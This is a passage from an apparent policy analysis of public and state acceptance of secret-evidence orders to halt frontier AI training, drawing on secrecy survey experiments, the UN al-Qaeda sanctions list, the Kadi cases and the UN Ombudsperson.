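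All respondents asked about a given policy area rated the same agreement, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good). Compared with giving no information about the process, secrecy lowered the rating by 0.31 for the trade agreement and 0.49 for the environmental one, or 0.40 overall. Openness raised it by only 0.14. Juhl and Hilpert estimate that secrecy reduced the chance of a favourable rating by about 16 percentage points on average, even though the finished agreement was published.

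Germans and Myrick's American respondents reacted fairly similarly to secrecy while the result was still uncertain. The German respondents knew only what the agreement would probably do, so they resembled hers before they learned the outcome. The loss was 0.40 on a six-point scale in Germany, or 8% of the range, and 0.60 on a seven-point scale in Myrick's study, or 10%. The German public seems to care more about secrecy only when compared with her respondents after they learned the outcome.

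In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, an international deal on intellectual property that governments had been negotiating since 2006. According to Juhl and Hilpert, the secrecy of the talks was one of the main reasons, along with fears for individual freedoms. The case doesn't show how much secrecy alone contributed, but it shows that hostile publics and their representatives can stop an agreement that governments have already negotiated.

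### Which reasons for secrecy people accept

People object more to some reasons for secrecy than to others. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, asked American adults about security and economic agreements and randomly varied the government's justification for negotiating in secret: improving the chance of a deal, protecting sensitive information, or avoiding criticism from opponents at home or abroad. Respondents generally disliked secret negotiations, but they were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid domestic criticism.

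In the second experiment of *Why So Secretive?*, some respondents read that more than 80% of the public opposed American interference. This lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but secrecy did not significantly lower it further when the policy was unpopular. People seem more willing to forgive a government for acting secretly against public opinion than for using secrecy to escape criticism.

The issuer of a halt might have acceptable reasons to withhold sensitive information, such as protecting a source inside a laboratory or avoiding the spread of a dangerous method. But a developer facing a large loss will tell the public that the tests were poor and that the issuer wants to keep other scientists from criticising them. People who can't see the evidence have no direct way to decide between the two explanations. Giving an acceptable reason should help, but only among people who believe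 it.

### Anonymous briefings and abuses of classification

Governments rarely keep a controversial secret completely. Banka and Quinn (2018), in *Killing Norms Softly*, use the term "quasi-secrecy" for a mixture of official secrecy, leaks and selective disclosure that leaves the public broadly aware of what the government is doing. They argue from a detailed case study that quasi-secrecy helped the United States make its targeted killings of suspected terrorists seem normal and legitimate, while avoiding some of the risks of disclosure.

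*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) tests part of the idea experimentally, with two nationally representative samples. People were more inclined to support a government's covert action when anonymous officials talked about it than when a similar message came from a named source, apparently because anonymous messages led them to infer that the action was succeeding. The political leanings of the source and the audience did not explain the effect. This fits the suggestion by Schneier's readers that people trust what officials don't seem to have prepared for them.

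An issuer could be tempted to brief journalists anonymously about evidence it can't publish. This might raise public confidence for a while, but it wouldn't make the orders more accurate. It would work equally well for a false alarm, since officials can give the same reassuring briefing whether their evidence is weak or strong. Anonymous briefings could also break the third party rule on shared intelligence.

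Confidence gained this way is also fragile. In *Documents and democracy*, Maxey and Butler (2025) ran survey experiments that varied what kind of document the White House had classified, whether it had handled top secret documents correctly, and whether civilian or military officials were to blame for any mishandling. They found that the public generally tolerates secrecy and executive power, but that when people learned of abuses, they thought less of the president and lost confidence in democratic institutions as a whole.

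If the same pattern held for a halt, the public might put up with secret evidence for years and then react sharply to one proven abuse, such as an issuer classifying a test result to protect a favoured company. The blame would probably spread to the governments that had enforced the order. The risk is greater for an issuer that plans to use its power repeatedly than for one that expects to use it once.

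### Competence, concealment and party loyalty

The positive and negative findings are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Travers and colleagues asked people to judge the quality of information, and a classified label suggests that experts put effort into obtaining it. Myrick, like Juhl and Hilpert, asked people to rate what a government had done without telling the public, which makes secrecy look more like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. A person could believe both that intelligence agencies know more than newspapers do and that governments hide too much.

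In US polling, most people value the intelligence agencies but also think they could disclose more. *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Nguyen and Busby) reports two surveys for the University of Texas at Austin, each with a final sample of 1,000 adults. In 2024, 62% said the agencies play a vital role in protecting the country, and only 5% said the country no longer needs them. Most thought the agencies were effective at preventing terrorist attacks (83%) and at learning the plans of hostile governments (80%). But 65% also thought the agencies could tell the public more without becoming less effective, and only 48% thought they were effective at respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

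An official who told Americans that the agencies had discovered a dangerous model would therefore start with considerable credibility, but most Americans, especially the young, would doubt a claim that the agencies could reveal nothing about it. Among those born after 1997, 80% thought the agencies could share more, compared with 56% of those born between 1946 and 1964.

Trust also depends on who is president. In 2024, under President Biden, 85% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the agencies were effective at helping the president develop sound foreign policies. In 2020, under President Trump, the figures were 49% for Democrats and 79% for Republicans. As Slick and colleagues point out, the public sees little of this part of the agencies' work, so people were probably judging it by whether they liked the president.

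Partisan trust in intelligence agencies is a serious problem for any policy that relies on evidence people can't see. These surveys suggest that many Americans would change their estimate of f, the issuer's false alarm rate, after an election, even if the analysts and their methods stayed the same. A halt that lasted through a change of president might lose half of its supporters and win over half of its opponents without any new evidence about the model. Ratings of the agencies' work against terrorism, however, were similar across the parties, perhaps because few people see terrorism as a partisan issue, but AI might become one.

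Americans also disagree about who should oversee the agencies. When the 2024 survey asked which institution should be mainly responsible, 28% chose the National Security Council, 22% Congress, 21% the heads of the agencies, 13% the courts and 11% the president. No existing type of overseer would start out as the preferred choice of even a third of Americans, although an independent reviewer may be the obvious remedy for evidence that the public can't see.

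### Would people accept a halt on an AI model?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to an AI restriction when they are told the reasons for it. The closest is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

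People chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. People favored safety in all seven countries, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. These results suggest that many people would sympathize with the purpose of a halt before hearing any argument about the evidence.

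The public would not necessarily be sympathetic to an international body that ordered a halt. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. The United States and China host the leading developers, so resistance to a halt is likely to be strongest there anyway. Secret evidence would make it easy for either government to argue at home that it favours safety and objects only to taking orders from abroad on grounds its citizens may not examine.

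Older polls also found support for slowing AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60% of respondents in 2023 backed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The call was made in an open letter, so the public didn't have to accept a conclusion based on secret tests. The proposed pause was also short. A halt order with no end date would be harder to support, particularly if nobody could explain what would end it.

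Support also rises when people hear about specific harms. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which information about deceptive uses of AI in elections made respondents more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among people who did not receive that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. An issuer that can't describe the danger in any detail loses one of the few known ways to increase support for a halt. It might still gain some support by saying what kind of harm the model could do, without explaining how to cause it.

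The experiments on secrecy are better evidence about the general public than about developers. Their respondents lost nothing from the policies they judged, and most of the public would lose little at first from a training halt, since the models they already use would keep working. Engineers and investors would lose much more. The most influential people may also favour caution less than the average citizen does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

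The experiments provide the least evidence about publics outside the country that holds the secret. Myrick's respondents were judging their own government, which they could vote out, and the officials in the documents used by Travers and colleagues were American too. Even the German respondents were judging an agreement the European Union had negotiated on their behalf. A South Korean asked to accept a pause because American and Chinese officials had seen the evidence could not vote out either government. The secrecy heuristic might still operate if South Koreans think highly of American intelligence. But Americans themselves disagree by about 30 percentage points over how well their agencies serve the president, depending on which party holds the White House, and foreigners have less reason to trust those agencies.

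## What happened when courts and states rejected secret UN sanctions evidence?

Since 2001 the UN Security Council has ordered every member state to freeze the money of people it associates with al-Qaeda, often because of intelligence that very few of them had seen. The orders covered bank accounts and travel, and most of the targets were individuals with little power. But governments had to enforce them against private parties on someone else's word, as they would with a training halt.

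### How a name got on the list

Resolution 1267 of October 1999 required states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. It also set up a Sanctions Committee of all fifteen Security Council members. Later resolutions extended the freeze to bin Laden's associates anywhere in the world and added a travel ban.

Any state could propose a name for the list. *Blacklisted*, a critical report by Sullivan and Hayes for the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, describes the committee's role as purely administrative. If no member objected within a few days, the name was added, usually with little or no discussion. Members had only 48 hours to object until a reform in December 2006 gave them five working days, according to *Addressing Challenges to Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker and Eckert, 2009).

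The other committee members often saw very little of the evidence. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2010), written by the committee's experts, notes that before 2005 a state did not have to submit any supporting information when it proposed a name. In mid-2008, more than 400 of the 488 entries still lacked a full statement of the case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States proposed many names based on classified intelligence that it did not share with other members. Biersteker and Eckert found that hardly anyone questioned these proposals because sympathy for the United States was so strong.

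Martin Scheinin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wrote in his foreword to *Blacklisted* that some states apparently needed only to assert that they had intelligence. On the 1267 committee, even a permanent member with a veto might have to take another government's word. MIRI's draft agreement would be stricter in this respect, since the United States and China would both see all the evidence for a halt.

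At first, nobody had to tell a person that he had been listed, and there was no procedure for getting off the list. From 2002, a listed person could ask his own government to take up the case with the state that had proposed listing him. From 2007, he could write to an office in the UN secretariat, but the committee still decided by consensus, so any one member could block his removal without giving a reason.

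Once a name was on the list, governments had to freeze the person's funds, stop anyone in their territory from giving him money, and keep him from travelling. The UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions and gives that duty priority over other treaties. The sanctions had no expiry date. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, copied the names into an EU regulation.

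### The Kadi case

Yassin Abdullah Kadi was a businessman from Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the last judgment in his case, traces his listing to a US request. The US Treasury designated him a terrorist on 12 October 2001, the UN committee listed him on 17 October, and the Commission added him to the EU regulation on 19 October. He sued in December.

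The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed the case in September 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no choice in adopting the regulation, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision. It said a court could do that only to protect *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law from which no state may depart, and found that the freeze broke none of them.

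On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this decision in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008). It held that EU courts must in principle fully review whether EU measures respect fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a Security Council resolution (full text in the materials for NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008)). The EU must tell a listed person the grounds when it lists him or as soon as possible afterwards, and must then hear his response. It need not warn him beforehand, because a warning could give him time to move his money.

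The court also accepted that security might justify withholding some material from the listed person, but not that it could put a measure beyond review. It told judges to find techniques that would protect sources and still treat the person fairly. The EU's Council of ministers had given no evidence to Kadi or to the judges, and maintained that courts were not entitled to examine it. The court therefore annulled the freeze on Kadi and on Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

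The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, which the Commission sent to Kadi on 22 October. The committee accused him of running a charitable foundation that had joined al-Qaeda, hiring a man who worked with bin Laden to manage its European offices, and owning firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. It also cited a militant leader's statement that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia, and said that people might have planned an attack at a Sarajevo bank in which Kadi held shares. Kadi had less than three weeks to reply. He sent documents showing that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had dropped criminal investigations of him, and asked for the evidence. The Commission did not have the evidence but kept him on the list, and he sued again.

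In September 2010 the General Court went further than the higher court had, holding that judges must check whether the evidence behind a listing was accurate, reliable and consistent, even if that evidence was secret. The Commission had treated the UN's conclusion as binding, refused Kadi the evidence, and relied on allegations too vague to answer. The court annulled the freeze, stressing that it had lasted almost ten years.

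The Commission, the Council of Ministers and the United Kingdom appealed, supported by thirteen other member states. They argued that the judges were endangering the uniform application of UN sanctions, and that the EU could not obtain the evidence because it came from a UN member's confidential submissions.

In its final judgment, on 18 July 2013, the European Court of Justice accepted part of that argument. It ruled that the EU does not violate a person's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence that only the UN committee or one of its members holds. The EU must give the person at least the summary of reasons, let him respond, and examine his response carefully and impartially. If he sues, the EU must show that at least one sufficient reason is well founded, and he does not have to prove his innocence.

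Judges may ask for confidential evidence, and the authority cannot refuse them by citing secrecy. The judges decide for themselves whether there is a good reason to withhold it from the sanctioned person. If there is, they can order that the person be given a summary, and they must consider whether the person's inability to respond makes the evidence less convincing. If the authority produces nothing, the judges must rule on the material they already have and disregard any reason for the sanctions that they cannot confirm.

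Kadi won under this more lenient test. The court found the allegation about Albanian firms too vague, since it did not name the firms or the extremists or give a date. The other allegations were specific enough, but the EU had produced no evidence for them and Kadi had disputed them in detail. The judges thought his 1992 hiring decision might have justified listing him in 2002, but not keeping him on the list in 2008.

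The result depended on which country's courts Kadi used. In March 2012, a US district court ruled against his challenge to his separate American listing (Eckert and Biersteker, *Due Process and Targeted Sanctions*, 2012).

### How much compliance the list lost

Biersteker and Eckert had counted more than thirty legal challenges by October 2009, including cases about national terrorist lists under a separate UN resolution. More than a third of the challenges to the 1267 list were brought outside European courts, including in the United States, Pakistan and Turkey. Biersteker and van den Herik (2025), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, count only formal challenges to UN listings and find 18 made before the UN's Ombudsperson began reviewing removal requests in 2010. In June 2008 the UN Security Council's monitoring team knew of 22 listed people and organisations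 with cases in court, fewer than one in twenty of the names on the list.

The cases were few, but they caused alarm. Biersteker and van den Herik describe a "legitimacy crisis" in which officials feared that European states would stop applying binding resolutions if the EU's highest court told them to, and that governments elsewhere would then feel less bound by them. More than fifty states complained about the lack of due process and transparency.

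Switzerland came closest to open defiance. In September 2009 the upper chamber of parliament voted unanimously that the government should stop applying the sanctions to anyone who had been on the list for more than three years without a court hearing, an independent remedy, an indictment or new incriminating evidence. The motion was narrow and still needed the lower chamber's approval when Biersteker and Eckert wrote. Elsewhere the resistance was about who had authority. The first case before the new UK Supreme Court challenged the government's power to apply the sanctions without an act of parliament. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, cited the 1267 system as an example of international rules made outside a proper rule-of-law context.

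Court rulings against complying with UN sanctions had less practical effect than officials feared. After the 2008 judgment, the Commission relisted both Kadi and Al Barakaat within the three months allowed. The UN removed Kadi from its list on 5 October 2012, before the 2013 judgment. As a result, neither Court of Justice ruling made the EU release the money of someone still under UN sanctions. The governments involved had not wanted to defy the UN, and fourteen EU member states, including the United Kingdom, asked the court to uphold the freeze.

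States often implemented the sanctions poorly because they lacked identifying details, not because they disagreed with the listings. In 2008, the entries for 77 individuals on the list lacked at least one of the four details (full name, date of birth, place of birth and nationality) that the monitoring team considered the minimum for effective enforcement. New Zealand's government once applied the sanctions to the wrong person. Withholding information causes some of these problems, since a state that submits a name with almost no supporting material also gives banks little to identify the person by.

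Most governments cooperated when the committee reviewed the whole list between 2008 and 2010. It sent 1,540 requests for information and received 1,227 replies, and more than a third of the missing replies concerned Taliban members whom the Afghan government was still investigating. But replying to a request is easier than enforcing an asset freeze. The UN Security Council's *Thirteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Implementation Monitoring Team* (2012) judged that the sanctions had become more effective over the previous eight years, although the Monitoring Team was assessing a system it had helped to run. The value of frozen assets would be a poor measure of compliance because it depends mainly on how rich the listed people are, and it would fall when the UN delisted a wealthy businessman even if every bank obeyed.

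The clearest sign of trouble is the drop in new names. Of the 488 entries on the list in June 2008, 267 dated from 2001, 54 from 2002, 77 from 2003, 44 from 2004, and only 46 from the next three and a half years. Biersteker and Eckert report that due process concerns had made some states reluctant to propose names. But most of the decline came years before any European court had annulled a listing, and the monitoring team attributes the committee's loss of momentum to the fading impetus of the 2001 attacks. States also had to start giving reasons for their proposals in 2005, which would have discouraged weak ones. The figures are consistent with some reluctance, but they don't show how many names the list lost because of it.

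Eckert and Biersteker also found that the reviews and procedural reforms had distracted the committee from preventing terrorism, and that the committee had made only limited efforts to strengthen enforcement. Most of the visible compliance cost therefore consisted of lawsuits, staff time and perhaps names missing from the sanctions list.

### Secrecy, lack of review or severity?

*The Security Council's 1267/1989 Targeted Sanctions Regime* (2015) argues that the essential problem was lack of access to confidential material. It proposes that the state with the intelligence should list a person first and defend the decision before its own courts, so the evidence never has to leave the country.

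The judgments only partly support that diagnosis. In 2008 the court objected that those listed had been given no reasons, no hearing and no effective review, but it accepted that some evidence might have to be kept secret from them. In 2013 it said that withholding evidence did not by itself make a listing unlawful. An EU authority could have won by showing the judges good evidence in confidence.

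But secrecy also caused review to fail. The Commission had only a summary of the evidence, so it could not properly examine Kadi's objections or defend the listing in court. Creating a right of appeal would not have helped much while the evidence stayed in Washington, because even an independent reviewer needs access to it.

The severity and length of the sanctions also mattered. Governments described the freeze as temporary and preventive, but many states considered it punitive in effect and objected that it had no expiry date. The General Court emphasized that Kadi had spent ten years under the freeze, and the final judgment treated old evidence as too weak to justify continuing it. A freeze that ended after six months would probably have produced few judgments, because most cases would have become pointless before a court could decide them.

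States also complained that the committee could list a person without consulting the country where he lived, even though that country often knew the most about him. According to the UN Security Council's monitoring team, this led to accusations of double standards and a feeling that the sanctions served the committee's members more than other countries. South Korea might make the same complaint about a pause ordered by an agency under American and Chinese control.

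The timing suggests that secrecy alone did not cause the resistance. Governments saw the least evidence in late 2001, when they objected least. The lawsuits and parliamentary motions came later, as the emergency receded and the freezes continued, even though states were by then receiving more information. In terms of the earlier model, governments in 2001 needed little proof because they thought the danger was likely and trusted the United States not to raise false alarms. An issuer might also need little proof just after an AI disaster, but it should not expect that trust to last as long as its orders.

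### Why a training halt would face more resistance

Obeying the 1267 list did most governments very little harm. Freezing a foreign businessman's account does no visible damage to a national economy, so a state might do it even if it thought the evidence was probably weak. A government that obeyed a training halt could lose its leading technology companies, so the same level of doubt that led to complaints and lawsuits about the list could lead to outright refusal.

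The list's history also shows that states can comply with sanctions despite having doubts about them. When the committee finally asked 89 states for information and whether listings were still appropriate, it received 161 proposals to remove names and accepted 45. These removals don't measure the false alarm rate, since some of the people had died and others might have changed. But many governments had evidently been enforcing sanctions that they, or another state involved, no longer thought appropriate.

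Few listed people went to court, and many of the others presumably lacked the money or a sympathetic jurisdiction. An order to halt frontier training would affect a handful of companies with large legal departments, and a single successful lawsuit could exempt a large share of the world's frontier training. These companies could also move staff and copies of a model to a country that rejects the order, although moving thousands of chips would be much harder.

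A developer would be well placed to use the 2013 test. Kadi's detailed replies helped him because the EU had no evidence to set against them, though he did not have to disprove the allegations. A developer could reply in even more detail, since it has the model and can publish its own evaluations. If a European government enforced a halt based on a short summary and the company answered in detail, judges applying the same approach would disregard any reason the government could not substantiate. They might be more lenient with a measure against a company's computers than with one that ruined a man's reputation and disrupted his family life. The court's argument for acting without warning would be weaker for a halt because nobody can move a data centre overnight, though an engineer could copy a model's weights before inspectors arrived.

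Most frontier developers are outside Europe, however. Kadi lost in Washington, which suggests that American judges may be less willing to overrule a security finding, and a Chinese company would have to sue in China. The issuer might therefore win in the courts that cover most frontier developers but lose in Europe. European developers could then continue while their American competitors had to stop.

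Courts are also slow. Kadi's litigation took more than eleven years, while a frontier training run takes months. If a developer waited for a final judgment, its rivals would train better models long before it came, so the developer would ask a court to suspend the order immediately. The judge would then have to decide within days, probably based only on the issuer's summary and the developer's reply.

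## How far did the UN Ombudsperson repair the damage?

In December 2009, fifteen months after the European Court of Justice first annulled the freeze on Yassin Kadi's money, the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson. The ombudsperson, an official outside the sanctions committee, hears from people on the al-Qaeda list, sees any secret evidence governments agree to share, and advises the committee whether to remove them. An issuer of training halts could appoint a similar reviewer, so it matters whether the ombudsperson changed how courts and governments regarded the list.

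### How the office got its powers

In *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, Lang reconstructs the negotiations, mainly from interviews with American and German diplomats. Britain and France pushed hardest for the new office because the Kadi judgment bound them. China, Russia and the United States at first called the matter a European problem. The US State Department later supported the office because it wanted to end the dispute over the list's legitimacy. The Treasury objected that its own entries rested on extensive intelligence, and doubted that anything short of full judicial review would satisfy European judges. The State Department won, but the ombudsperson could only offer "observations", and any one of the committee's fifteen members could still keep a name on the list.

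American officials expected Kimberly Prost, the first ombudsperson, to favour delisting very rarely. She submitted twenty reports in her first two years, and seventeen proposed delisting.

European courts continued to rule against the list, so the Council strengthened the ombudsperson's office in June 2011 with resolution 1989. During the negotiations, the Chinese deputy ambassador reportedly asked his British and French colleagues, "can you just make this problem with the judges go away?" Russia agreed to the resolution only in return for moving the Taliban names, most of which it had proposed, to a separate list. Those on that list have no access to the ombudsperson.

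### From petition to decision

A listed person can start the process with a short email that identifies him and explains why he wants to be removed. The ombudsperson then asks governments for information, including the one that proposed the listing and those of his countries of residence and nationality. She also consults the committee's monitoring team and searches public sources. The original rules allowed two months for this stage, plus up to two more if necessary. It took six months in each of the six recent cases that Richard Malanjum, the fourth ombudsperson, describes in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024).

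The next stage, which the rules call dialogue, lasts two to four months. It centres on a meeting that lasts from several hours to two days, usually with the petitioner's lawyer present. The ombudsperson describes the case against the petitioner, questions him and hears his side. For many listed people, this is the only time they meet a representative of the sanctions regime.

The ombudsperson then writes a report of twenty to fifty pages that sets out and analyses the facts and ends with a recommendation. If she recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list. If she recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep them. Diplomats call this "reverse consensus" because removing a name previously required unanimity.

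Any member of the committee can instead ask that the Security Council decide whether to delist the person, and a single permanent member could then veto the delisting. The United States and Russia insisted on this safeguard. American negotiators worried that an ombudsperson might recommend delisting Osama bin Laden.

### The test and the secret evidence

Prost had to invent the standard of proof, because the Council had given her no rules of evidence. She asks whether there is enough information to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This standard is easier for a government to meet than a criminal court's. The ombudsperson can rely on intelligence that a court might exclude, and may hold a petitioner's refusal to answer against him. But she disregards any allegation that comes without underlying information, so a government can't keep someone on the list by telling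 her, in Prost's words as quoted by Lang, "don't worry, we got info on this guy".

The ombudsperson rules only on whether the information available today justifies keeping someone on the list, not on whether the committee was right to list him in, say, 2001. This lets a government agree to remove a name without admitting a mistake, and it helps a petitioner who has broken with al-Qaeda since his listing. But nobody ever establishes that a listing was wrong from the start, so a person the committee listed by mistake gets no acknowledgement or compensation.

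Governments share confidential information with the ombudsperson voluntarily. In Resolution 1989, the Security Council asks them to provide it "where appropriate", but the ombudsperson cannot compel them. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified material and one for a single case. An agreement sets in advance the conditions on which a government will share information and how the ombudsperson may use it in the report. Many governments contribute nothing. Malanjum notes that seven states did not reply in the two cases that ended between April and September 2024.

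The test partly makes up for this weakness. If a government withholds its evidence, the ombudsperson may find that the listing lacks a credible basis, so a government that wants to keep a name on the list has a strong reason to share it. The government has no such reason to share evidence that favours the petitioner, and the ombudsperson may never learn that such evidence exists.

A petitioner hears the substance of the allegations but doesn't see the documents behind them. He may have to answer questions about a telephone call from fifteen years ago without reading the transcript. One lawyer told Lang that the "dialogue" was an eight-hour interrogation based on undisclosed material. At first, the letter announcing the result gave no reasons. The ombudsperson began sending petitioners summaries with reasons in 2017, and resolution 2734 of June 2024 now entitles them to a redacted copy of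 the full report whether they win or lose. Malanjum considers the redacted report a nearly complete account of the case, but it arrives after the decision, so it helps a refused petitioner only if he applies again.

The same resolution improved access for governments. The ombudsperson now sends the full report immediately to the petitioner's home state and to states that provided substantive information but do not sit on the committee. Under a similar rule, the South Korean government could read an independent assessment of the evidence for halting a Korean company's training run. MIRI's draft agreement does not guarantee that access.

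### Who gets off the list, and how fast

The office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025, according to Malanjum's *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil* (2025). Of these, 105 had completed the process, and the committee had granted 72 and refused 33. The granted petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The committee removed at least one more petitioner, the Kuwaiti Hajjaj al-Ajmi, on 9 June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

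Petitioners have become less successful. Subtracting the United Nations (2018) totals for August 2018 from the 2025 totals gives the results since then.

| Period | Completed cases | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to March 2025 | 31 | 15 | 16 | 48% |

The most likely explanation is that the weakest listings were removed first. Many dated from the rush of late 2001, whereas former officials told Lang that getting a name listed now takes a government long and demanding work. But the later figure rests on only 31 cases, and different ombudspersons may have judged similar evidence differently.

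These percentages, like the committee's own removals, don't measure the false alarm rate, and people with strong cases may be more likely to apply. American diplomats still believe that most of the people removed should have stayed on the list. The ombudsperson often sees only part of the intelligence about a suspect, so a government that knows more may disagree with her in good faith. However, Lang cites a 2018 study that found no reports of delisted people returning to terrorism.

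Up to September 2022, the average case took 10.6 months from petition to decision. Two cases that ended in mid-2024 took 13 and 14 months. These cases were far faster than Kadi's lawsuits, but a developer that waited as long would still have lost most of the value of its training run.

Most listed people never apply. Lang counts 99 petitioners among the 432 individuals ever listed by September 2022, and they applied an average of 9.1 years after being listed. Some of those who didn't apply presumably didn't know about the office, distrusted it, or feared giving away their address. The committee removed 63 people from the list on the ombudsperson's recommendation and another 114 without a completed ombudsperson review, mostly during its own periodic reviews of the list.

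### Why the committee has never overturned a recommendation

The committee had not overturned any recommendation by September 2022, when Lang's figures end, and Malanjum's 2024 report mentions no later case. The recommendations stood even though two or three members routinely vote against those to delist. Under the 2009 rule, any one of these members could have kept the person on the list.

The committee came closest to overruling the Ombudsperson in 2012, over the recommendation to delist Saad al-Faqih, a former professor of medicine and prominent critic of the Saudi government. Saudi Arabia lobbied heavily to keep him on the list, and its leaders telephoned the British prime minister and the German foreign minister. Twelve of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones, voted to reject the recommendation. Many of the twelve did not believe al-Faqih belonged on the list but wanted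 to avoid offending an ally. He was removed because Germany, South Africa and Guatemala held out. Germany had privately decided to give in if it was the only member objecting.

The twelve could still have taken the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member could have kept al-Faqih on the list. US State Department officials talked them out of it. They thought a referral would wreck the new procedure, and Kadi's last case was still pending in Europe.

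In another case, the members who disagreed found a way round the rule. The committee accepted a recommendation to delist Ali Ahmed Nur Jim'ale, a Somali businessman accused of financing the militant group al-Shabaab. But he immediately went onto the UN's Somalia sanctions list, which had no ombudsperson, for the same alleged conduct. American diplomats described this to Lang as "our clever little way of getting around a very tricky problem". They also argued that he should have been on the Somalia list from the beginning.

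Lang concludes that reverse consensus makes the recommendations almost binding, because at least one of fifteen divided governments will usually want to protect the procedure. This is persuasive for sanctions on individuals, who rarely matter much to a permanent member. The United States can also keep a delisted person under its own sanctions, which affect banks far beyond its borders. But Lang thinks Saudi Arabia would certainly have blocked al-Faqih's removal if it had held a veto. The United States and China would care far more about a frontier training run than about almost any name on the list, and MIRI's draft gives each of them a veto.

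### Did courts and governments come to accept the list?

Judges did not accept the ombudsperson as a replacement for a court. In January 2010, about a month after the Council created the office, the UK Supreme Court welcomed the improvement but found that listed people still had no effective judicial remedy. The EU's General Court reached a similar conclusion that September. In 2013, the European Court of Justice held in Kadi's final case that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection, even though reverse consensus was already in force.

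Even so, the legal pressure eased. Between 2015 and 2017, EU courts dismissed the next challenges by people on the list. In one case, the General Court criticised the applicant, Mohammed al-Ghabra, for not petitioning the ombudsperson first. Lang reads this as a hint that judges might come to expect people to use the UN procedure before suing. The judges still reviewed EU sanctions themselves, but they had started to treat the office as a remedy worth trying.

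American diplomats credit the ombudsperson with relieving some of the pressure from European courts and restoring the list's legitimacy, but they helped design the office and so have some reason to think well of it. The al-Faqih vote is better evidence, because Germany defended the procedure against all five permanent members. Germany belongs to a group of mostly European states that had demanded fairer sanctions, and these states had gained something in the system that they wanted to protect.

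Other changes probably helped too. The committee began publishing reasons for its listings in 2008. New listings slowed to 166 people in the twelve years after the ombudsperson started work, so fewer people had grounds to sue. The committee's own reviews also removed many of the oldest names. Because these changes came within a few years of one another, it is impossible to tell from the fall in litigation how much the ombudsperson contributed. The office probably contributed substantially, since it gave the people most determined to fight their listing a cheaper and faster route than a lawsuit, and most of them won.

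The recovery also came after most of the damage. Governments had spent years in court and negotiations before the reviewer had enough authority to matter. An issuer that appointed its reviewer before its first order might avoid some of that damage, but it would not yet have a record showing that the reviewer made a difference.

### What critics say

The strictest legal critic was Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. In *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (2012), he objected that the Security Council, through its committee, both put people on the list and decided whether to take them off, which breaks the old rule that no one may judge their own case. Some members of the Council replied that the UN Charter does not allow any outside body to bind the Council. Emmerson disagreed, because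 the Charter limits the Council's powers and requires it to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, which include promoting human rights.

He also argued that the lack of independent judicial review was making the sanctions less effective as well as less fair, because courts had already struck down several of the laws implementing them.

Lang's main reply is that the committee has followed recommendations many of its members disliked, although critics expected a reviewer who could only recommend to have little influence. Emmerson wrote only two years after Prost started work, before most of this record of compliance existed. His objection of principle still holds, because a permanent member can still prevent any removal.

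Emmerson also pointed out that governments may hold back evidence that favours the petitioner, and reported lawyers' doubts about how much their clients learn. The ombudspersons believe that they convey the essence of each case in enough detail. Lang adds that the hearings must be reasonably fair because so many petitioners win. This is the weakest part of his defence, because a high success rate could mean that the listings were poor. Nor does it show whether the hearings were fair to the people the committee refuses, who now make up about half of all cases and are the most likely to have lost because of evidence they couldn't see.

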